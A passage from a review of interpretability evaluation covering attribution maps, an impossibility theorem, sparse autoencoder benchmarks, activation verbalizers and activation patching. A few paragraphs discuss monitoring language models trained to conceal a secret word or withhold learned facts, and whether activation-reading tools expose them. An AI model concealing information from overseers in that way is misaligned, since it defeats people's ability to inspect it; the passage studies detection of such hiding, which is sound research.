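In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a null model to this kind of test. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag they had pasted onto pictures, and trained others that ignored it. They then showed tagged pictures to both kinds of network. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between the resulting attribution maps and a map that highlights only the tag. That map is correct for the networks that rely on the tag and wrong for the others.

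| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bone age from hand X-rays* | | | | |
| Network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| *Dog breeds* | | | | |
| Network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On dog breeds, Guided Backprop scored 0.88 for networks that used the tag and 0.81 for networks that didn't, so a high score is weak evidence that a network used the tag. The plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for networks that didn't use it. These results fit the earlier finding that some maps mostly trace edges, since a tag has sharp edges. On bone age, the gaps between the two kinds of network were larger, from 0.09 to 0.21, but someone who saw only one network's map would have trouble using them.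 None of the methods reliably detected a third kind of cue, a blurred background.

In practice, people may not know which cue to look for and may have no pictures that contain it. For bone-age X-rays without the tag, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. The lower figures are hard to interpret, because maps from two sound networks would also differ somewhat. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another measure for the same situation and concluded more hopefully that some explanations may be effective.

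Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests a network's sensitivity to concepts the user names in advance.

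### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a popular group of methods can't guarantee correct answers to a common kind of question, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. A positive attribution for income doesn't guarantee that the answer is yes.

Two invented models with a single input show why it doesn't. The actual input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

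- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B is f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and f(x) = 2 − x after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. But a small increase in the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which way the output will move.

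The theorem extends this to many inputs. It applies to methods that are complete and also linear, which means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution is the same as if its function stood alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. There are two further assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
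- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any chosen behavior near the example, joined to simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now take any rule for deciding between two kinds of local behavior, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let its sensitivity be the chance that it detects the behavior when it is present, and its specificity the chance that it correctly reports its absence, each for the worst possible model. Then

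specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, so no such rule can do better than guessing.

The theorem is about the worst possible model, so it doesn't show that attributions for a particular trained network are random. Training might produce only well-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attributions could predict both the effect of raising or lowering a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

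The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions correctly identify the behavior of a linear model. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes. A researcher can also skip attribution and run the model many times on altered inputs. In one example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too abruptly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarizes the result as showing that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models, but the theorem covers less than that.

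The analogy test has no counterpart to this theorem. The closest result is the observation that LRCos gives the same classifier when the training pairs are shuffled. In both cases, the method discards information needed to answer the question, and accuracy elsewhere cannot recover it.

### Attribution in language models

Most of these experiments used image networks from before 2022. Recent work on language models scores the words or sentences of a prompt instead, but still relies heavily on deletion. The two main measures are usually called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much the model's output changes when the prompt is cut down to its highest-scoring text, and comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when that text is removed.

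Papers don't define "sufficiency" consistently. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), it is the drop in the model's evidence when only the important words remain, so a low value is good. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), it is the change when those words are removed. Two "sufficiency" scores may therefore measure opposite things.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) includes a random baseline. The researchers had a language model write one text from the selected sentences and another from the rest, then checked how well each supported the original output. If the selection is good, the first text should support the output better than the second. When the sentences were selected at random, the first text supported it less well, so a method must do better than chance to get the expected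 result.

They also scored the gap by cosine similarity. Simple string matching did well on this measure because it selects sentences that share words with the output. This is nearly the original similarity error, since a method can score well by selecting sentences that resemble the output, whether or not the model used them.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method scored higher than an older way of using the same attributions in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11%. The comparisons used two sets of questions and the models Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They rank the two approaches but don't show how far either is ahead of a random order.

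None of these papers reports, as its main result, how much a method outperforms a baseline that uses only position, such as always choosing the first or last sentence. Such a baseline would be useful because *Explanation Bias is a Product* found that attribution methods are biased toward certain words and positions. If the important evidence also tends to appear in those positions, a method could score well from its bias alone, as the blob in the middle of a photograph could.

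Some deletion tests also favor methods that give larger scores. In one kind, words with higher scores are more likely to stay in the prompt, so these methods leave more of it intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects this by making every method keep the same expected amount of text. Analogy scores likewise can't be compared fairly unless they come from vocabularies of the same size.

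Unnatural inputs are still a problem because a prompt with missing words may be unlike anything in the training text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes addressing this during training. It defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change within a stated tolerance and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way. It argues that gradient methods fail the first condition and removal methods usually fail the second.

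Attributions can also predict the size of an effect but not its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 sparse autoencoder latents with the effects of changing those latents inside the model. With a linear probe, SHAP's scores correlated at 0.256 with the size of the effects and −0.054 with their direction. The probe's own weights, which require no attribution method, correlated at 0.410 with the direction.

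A possible reason is that, for a linear formula, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the latent's value and its average. A latent with a positive weight therefore gets a negative score whenever its value is below average, even though increasing it would still raise the probe's output.

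## Do benchmarks for sparse autoencoders and verbal descriptions repeat these errors?

Several of the usual scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) stay high when researchers randomize part of the SAE or the whole language model, so high scores alone are weak evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned. Methods that describe activations in ordinary words have a related problem, because a language model that reads only the input text does just as well on some of their benchmarks. But in both areas, a few tests do separate the method from its baselines.

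### How researchers train and score an SAE

An SAE turns a vector of activations h into a list of latent values z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = f(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

The first line is the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The function f sets most values to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest, as in a TopK SAE. The second line is the decoder, which gives each latent j a fixed direction dⱼ. There are often 32 times as many latents as there are numbers in h. In the original design, training minimizes the average of

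‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many active latents. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Researchers hope that the directions will match features the model uses, and they usually support this with four scores.

| Score | How researchers compute it | Score if the SAE contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The share of the variation in h that ĥ reproduces | 0 |
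| Automated interpretability | One language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new texts activate it | 0.5 |
| Sparse probing | A probe predicts a property, such as sentiment, from the latent that best separates the examples | 0.5 |
| Causal editing | Researchers swap latent values to change one fact and check that other facts stay the same | about 0.5 |

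In causal editing, a researcher might replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping that the model will place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages the rate at which intended changes occur and the rate at which other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would get 0 on the first rate and 1 on the second.

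The usual test in automated interpretability is fairly easy, because the texts that don't activate the latent are usually random. Suppose a latent is active only on "Tuesday" and its description is "days of the week". The description is wrong, but it would score almost perfectly because few random texts mention any day. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies and rate this kind of test as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they want the description to distinguish the latent from similar ones.

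### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

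When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 even though it explained about 67% of the variance.

The recovered features were almost all common ones, and a rough calculation shows how this can go with a good reconstruction score. The frequencies ranged from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·², spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9% of features therefore account for

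1 − 10^(−0.09 × 4.3) ≈ 59%

of all feature activity. Explained variance gives each feature weight in proportion to how often it occurs, much as the average over Google questions gave capitals more weight than any other relation.

The artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways. TopK's advantage, for example, did not carry over to the language models that Korznikov and colleagues tested next. But the experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can reach an explained variance of 0.7 while missing most of the features.

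### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by preventing part of the SAE from learning:

- A frozen decoder keeps random latent directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to activate each latent.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
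- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what activates each latent. Only the activation threshold and the decoder can learn.

They trained these on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Their summary scores are 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives more detail for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs.

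| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every score. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scores 0.554, only slightly better than the 0.5 for doing nothing.

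In other layers, the baselines nearly matched the trained SAE on causal editing mainly because the trained SAE did badly too, so the test could hardly have separated any two SAEs. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama, one frozen JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

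### Are the frozen SAEs null models?

All three baselines learn something, so their high scores may reflect that learning. This is a serious objection, but it applies differently to each baseline.

Automated interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. The autoencoder with a frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder, so it isn't a null model for either score. Even its decoder directions contain some information from the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly at random instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and the sparse probing score fell from 0.692 to 0.669.

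The soft-frozen decoder is further from random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach the exact direction of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can get a long way towards a feature without reaching it. Let w be the latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length one, and let

d = 0.8w + 0.6f

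This d also has length one. Its cosine with w is 0.8, so the rule allows it, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline can therefore learn directions whose cosine with a feature is about thirty times that of a random direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowered the scores only a little, from 0.659 to 0.637 for sparse probing and from 0.728 to 0.681 for causal editing. By the same algebra, however, a latent under this limit can still have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. The researchers also found that latents in ordinary SAEs change direction slowly. After 10% of training, most latents of a JumpReLU SAE still had a cosine near 0.8 with their starting directions, while the explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value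 of 0.86. The soft-frozen baseline may therefore be better described as a partly trained SAE than as a random one.

Of the three, the frozen encoder is the closest to a null model for scores that depend on when latents are active, and the trained SAE is clearly ahead of it on those scores. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. In sparse probing with one latent, the trained SAE was 22 points above chance and the frozen encoder was 14 points above. Some of those 14 points are due to selection, because a few of the 73,728 random latents will separate positive from negative film reviews by luck.

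Training did improve the SAEs in this experiment, and Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the scores rather than of SAEs. Their trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, better sparse probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences. But the frozen SAEs show that an SAE can score high even when its latent directions are random or restricted, so a high score alone isn't good evidence that the directions are right.

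### SAEs on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. This gives a true null model for the claim that an SAE has found features the language model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. To score a description of a latent, they gave a language model texts with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the tokens that activated the latent.

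In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Explained variance and other reconstruction scores were also similar in many settings. As a further control, the team gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, and the interpretability scores for this control were close to chance.

That control suggests that the random models got their scores because each word still starts from the same vector every time, a regularity the control removed. A latent in a random model can therefore respond to "dogs", and a description such as "the word dogs" will predict its activations well. Hewitt and Liang's random part-of-speech tags exposed the same weakness in probes, which could do well just by recognizing words.

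Heap and colleagues tested this with a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent. If a share p_t of the latent's total activation falls on token t, the entropy is

−Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active only on "dogs" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise like this. Entropy separated trained from random models where the standard scores didn't, but it isn't a direct measure of abstraction, since the control with random inputs also had high entropy.

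The paper's title is broader than its results. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower for interpretability. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and in which SAEs found much more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. A forum comment on *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* says several interpretability researchers think the results are valid but partly due to the scoring procedure.

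Automated interpretability scores do reflect some real differences. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), SAE latents scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers. They still scored higher when the researchers tested descriptions only on random pieces of text, leaving out those chosen for the strongest activation, although all the scores fell. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons are active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width.

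These results are consistent with those of Heap and colleagues if the score mainly measures whether a unit responds to a narrow, describable set of texts. Sparse units are more likely to respond this way, whether the model is trained or random.

### Wording and meaning

A latent that represents a meaning should stay active when a text with that meaning is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They measured sensitivity, the chance that a latent active on the original text is also active on the paraphrase.

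Common latents were very stable, with a sensitivity between 0.956 and 0.998. Rare latents were less stable, increasingly so as the number of active latents, k, rose. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered their average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the same change improved reconstruction in the largest SAE, reducing the error from 1.35 to 0.89.

The cause seems to be the cutoff between the kth latent and the next one. A small change in wording can move a latent from just above the cutoff to below it. Latents nearest the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors, which raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

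A latent that disappears under paraphrase isn't necessarily bad, since it may correctly represent a particular word or grammatical form. But if a researcher describes that latent by its meaning, the paraphrase test can refute the description, while the usual reconstruction score can't.

### An audit of the scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. Besides those described above, SAEBench includes two scores that involve deleting latents:

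- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers delete the latents that matter most to one probe and measure how much more this harms that probe than the others.

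Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation must come from the test itself. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
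| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, deleting 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, deleting 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the gap between 0.692 and 0.721 in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse probing results would be too small to detect in single runs of the five-dataset test.

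In a second check, Chanin tracked four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. When 500 latents were deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting of 10 latents.

The third check used artificial data with 16,384 known features and 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each. For each SAE, Chanin paired the latents with true features and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark's scores and this average.

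| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well. SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting, but there it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's ranking was closer to the true one when Chanin applied it to features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, so it can't be measuring what its designers intended. Automated interpretability and causal editing need real text or a real language model, so this check could not test them.

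Researchers mostly use the benchmarks to choose between similar SAEs, the task for which they are weakest. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and split the variation in every score into differences between variants, differences between training runs and fluctuations during training. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants. Four of the seven assess reconstruction, and the others are causal editing and two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of training runs.

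### More datasets

Chanin found that the version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure. Expanding from five datasets to 113 resembles the move from the Google set to BATS, because five datasets, like the Google set's 14 relations, are a small and somewhat arbitrary sample of the properties a researcher might care about.

More datasets should also reduce noise. If each dataset contributed independent noise of the same size, going from 5 to 113 would divide the standard deviation by √(113/5), or about 4.8. In Chanin's rounded figures, the standard deviation fell ninefold for probes that use one latent, from 0.009 to 0.001, but only from 0.003 to 0.002 for probes that use five. The larger version also tunes each probe by cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out parts of the training data, so the added datasets may not explain the whole reduction.

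An average over 113 datasets could hide failures on whole types of property, so researchers need to report results by type, as they do with BATS.

### Simple probes as rivals

An SAE might also be justified by its usefulness. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the original activations. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse when labeled data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. A small set of meaningful latents might have helped in these conditions.

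The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison's conclusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a study in which SAE classifiers, which could combine information from the whole text, beat a baseline that used only the activations at the last token. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* added a baseline that also combined the original activations across the text, and this reduced the SAE's apparent advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the studies differ in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

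They give a similar example from attempts to control which language a model writes in. A direction computed as the difference between average activations for two languages scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. But the two versions worked at different layers, so the 42-point gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

Losing to a supervised probe is weaker evidence against an SAE than only matching a random SAE. The probe is trained on labels for the property it predicts, while the SAE has to cover everything in the activations without labels. A latent could correspond to a real feature of the model and still predict a researcher's chosen property less well than the probe does. The comparison tests how useful the SAE is, and the analogy literature also tended to confuse usefulness with evidence about structure. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with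 a well-tuned probe when the property is known in advance. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to discover features they haven't thought of, or to reuse one set of latents for many questions.

### Describing activations in words

Other methods describe activations in ordinary language, without a dictionary. A second language model, the verbalizer, receives activations from the model under study (the target) in place of some of its usual input and writes text about them. Patchscopes inserts an activation, along with a prompt, into a verbalizer that has not been trained for this task. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) and activation oracles train the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

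Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether such answers contain anything a reader couldn't get from the input text. They used a common benchmark of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

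| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

In a further experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. Averaged over the six question types, this method also got 64% right with Llama. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge.

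To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues trained target models on facts about invented people, such as their favorite foods and sports. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about each person's name, and LIT identified 72% of the countries of origin. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. When they invented the names and the answers too, every method scored 0%, even though the target model had learned the facts.

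The methods did better once the verbalizer had also learned the invented facts, with LIT averaging 24% and Patchscopes 35% over six types of question. But they did about as well, at 27% and 37%, when only the verbalizer had learned the facts. The target's activations couldn't have contained the facts in that case, so the verbalizer was apparently relying on its own training.

Activation oracles may be especially prone to this. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains the oracle partly to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activation, which teaches it to recover nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to such "text inversion" and reports that oracles also gave vague answers and confidently made things up. In a related post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle was tested on facts that the target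 model had learned to withhold, and it answered more readily when given no activations at all. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training in four ways but found only marginal gains in capability.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which have a built-in check. A verbalizer describes an activation, and a second network tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. For several Claude models, the reconstructions explain about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

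Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score shows only that a description is specific enough to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, a description that repeated the input text word for word could score highly, because the second network could compute the activation from the text. Explained variance has the same limitation here as it does for SAEs.

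Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence of this gap between reconstruction and usefulness. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the mathematical techniques the model was using and about the historical period of a text.

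### Is a text-only baseline the new ONLY-B?

A text-only baseline serves much the same purpose as Linzen's ONLY-B, which answered analogies without the offset. The baseline receives the same questions as the verbalizer but not the activations, so any success it has can't be evidence that reading the activations was necessary.

But this comparison is less clear-cut than Linzen's, because the result depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

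Each baseline suits a different question. An investigator who only wants to know the author's native language should use Opus and ignore the activations. For a claim about what Qwen represents, Opus is too strong a baseline, because it may work out things that Qwen doesn't represent. Qwen is a fairer baseline, but some doubt remains, because the verbalizer has had extra training and could be drawing the conclusion itself from text it has recovered.

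A better control keeps the text the same and changes the target model, because reading activations can beat reading the transcript only if the activations contain information that the input doesn't, such as a secret the model learned in fine-tuning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains this in formal terms.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers took models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and applied verbalizers trained on the original models. Three versions of one model received the same text but had different secrets, and the verbalizer gave three different answers. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have given the same answer each time, so this is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the model. The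 test plays the same role as shuffling the word pairs in pairing consistency, because in both the score depends on the claimed structure, and there would be no difference if the simpler explanation were right.

Such tests still need a check for lucky answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counted how often descriptions mentioned each secret word when the model being described had a different secret. Most words rarely appeared, but for one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets. A description that names "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than one that names an unusual word.

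Secret words are also an artificial case, and verbalizers have done less well at predicting behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models predicted whether a change to a prompt would change another model's response. Using only the transcript, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.82 for Gemma 3 27B. Adding SAEs, natural language autoencoders or a third kind of activation-based tool did not improve any model's predictions, and the first two made Gemini's worse. A repeat targeting Qwen3-8B also found no improvement. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better verbalizer wouldn't help.

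## Do interventions on the model avoid these errors?

Interventions avoid one of these errors because, unlike probes, they can show that changing a model's activations changes its output. But restricted answers, weak baselines and unrepresentative examples can still make the evidence look stronger than it is. In some studies, an intervention had the expected effect even after researchers replaced the weights under study with random numbers.

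### Activation patching on one prompt

In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a model's activations from one input to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activations of one component, such as a single layer.
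2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual and see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If the answer becomes "Paris", the saved activations contained enough information for later parts of the model to change the answer. But the component might carry only the landmark's identity, with later layers supplying the city, so this result doesn't show that the component stores the Eiffel Tower's location.

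Some patches are bound to succeed. The model computes its next word from the final layer's activations at the last position in the prompt, so copying all of those from one prompt to another would transfer the answer to any question in any network. A failed patch is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that removing a component may leave a model's behavior unchanged because another pathway compensates.

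### Scoring only two words

Much of the research on patching uses a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John visiting a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the right answer is "Mary". Researchers often score only the logit difference between the two names:

logit difference = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)]

In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the average is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Makelov and colleagues measure how much of this difference a patch removes:

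reduction = 1 − (difference after the patch) / (difference before)

At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% John is more likely. But the score leaves out every other word in the vocabulary, as these invented probabilities show.

| Next word | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mary | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| John | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| All other words | 0.09 | 0.15 |
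| *Logit difference, Mary over John* | 3.40 | −0.69 |

The reduction is 120%, so the patch looks like a complete success. Yet the model's most likely next word is "the" in both cases.

A logit difference compares only two names, which is a tighter restriction than in the analogy test, where three words were excluded and all the others remained candidates. It can support the claim that a patch raises the logit of one name relative to the other, but not that the patch makes the model output "John".

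The score can also change a lot without changing the answer when the two names are the model's top choices. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, give the example of a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. If the other name has the remaining probability, the reduction is about 50%, but the right name is still more likely.

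Makelov and colleagues defend the logit-difference measure because several components often contribute to the same signal. If each of three components shifts the difference by half, together they will change the answer. In Wu and colleagues' own results, for example, patching any single attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) in one layer of GPT-2 changed none of the answers, while patching the combined output of that layer's heads changed about 48%. Counting changed answers can therefore miss partial contributions, and the logit difference can exaggerate them, so both are worth reporting.

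### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

Researchers who expect features to be directions often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length one, and h and h′ are the activations on the two inputs, the patched activations are

h + (h′ · v − h · v) v

Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this can mislead. It has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output:

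hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit:

patched units = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

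output = 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5

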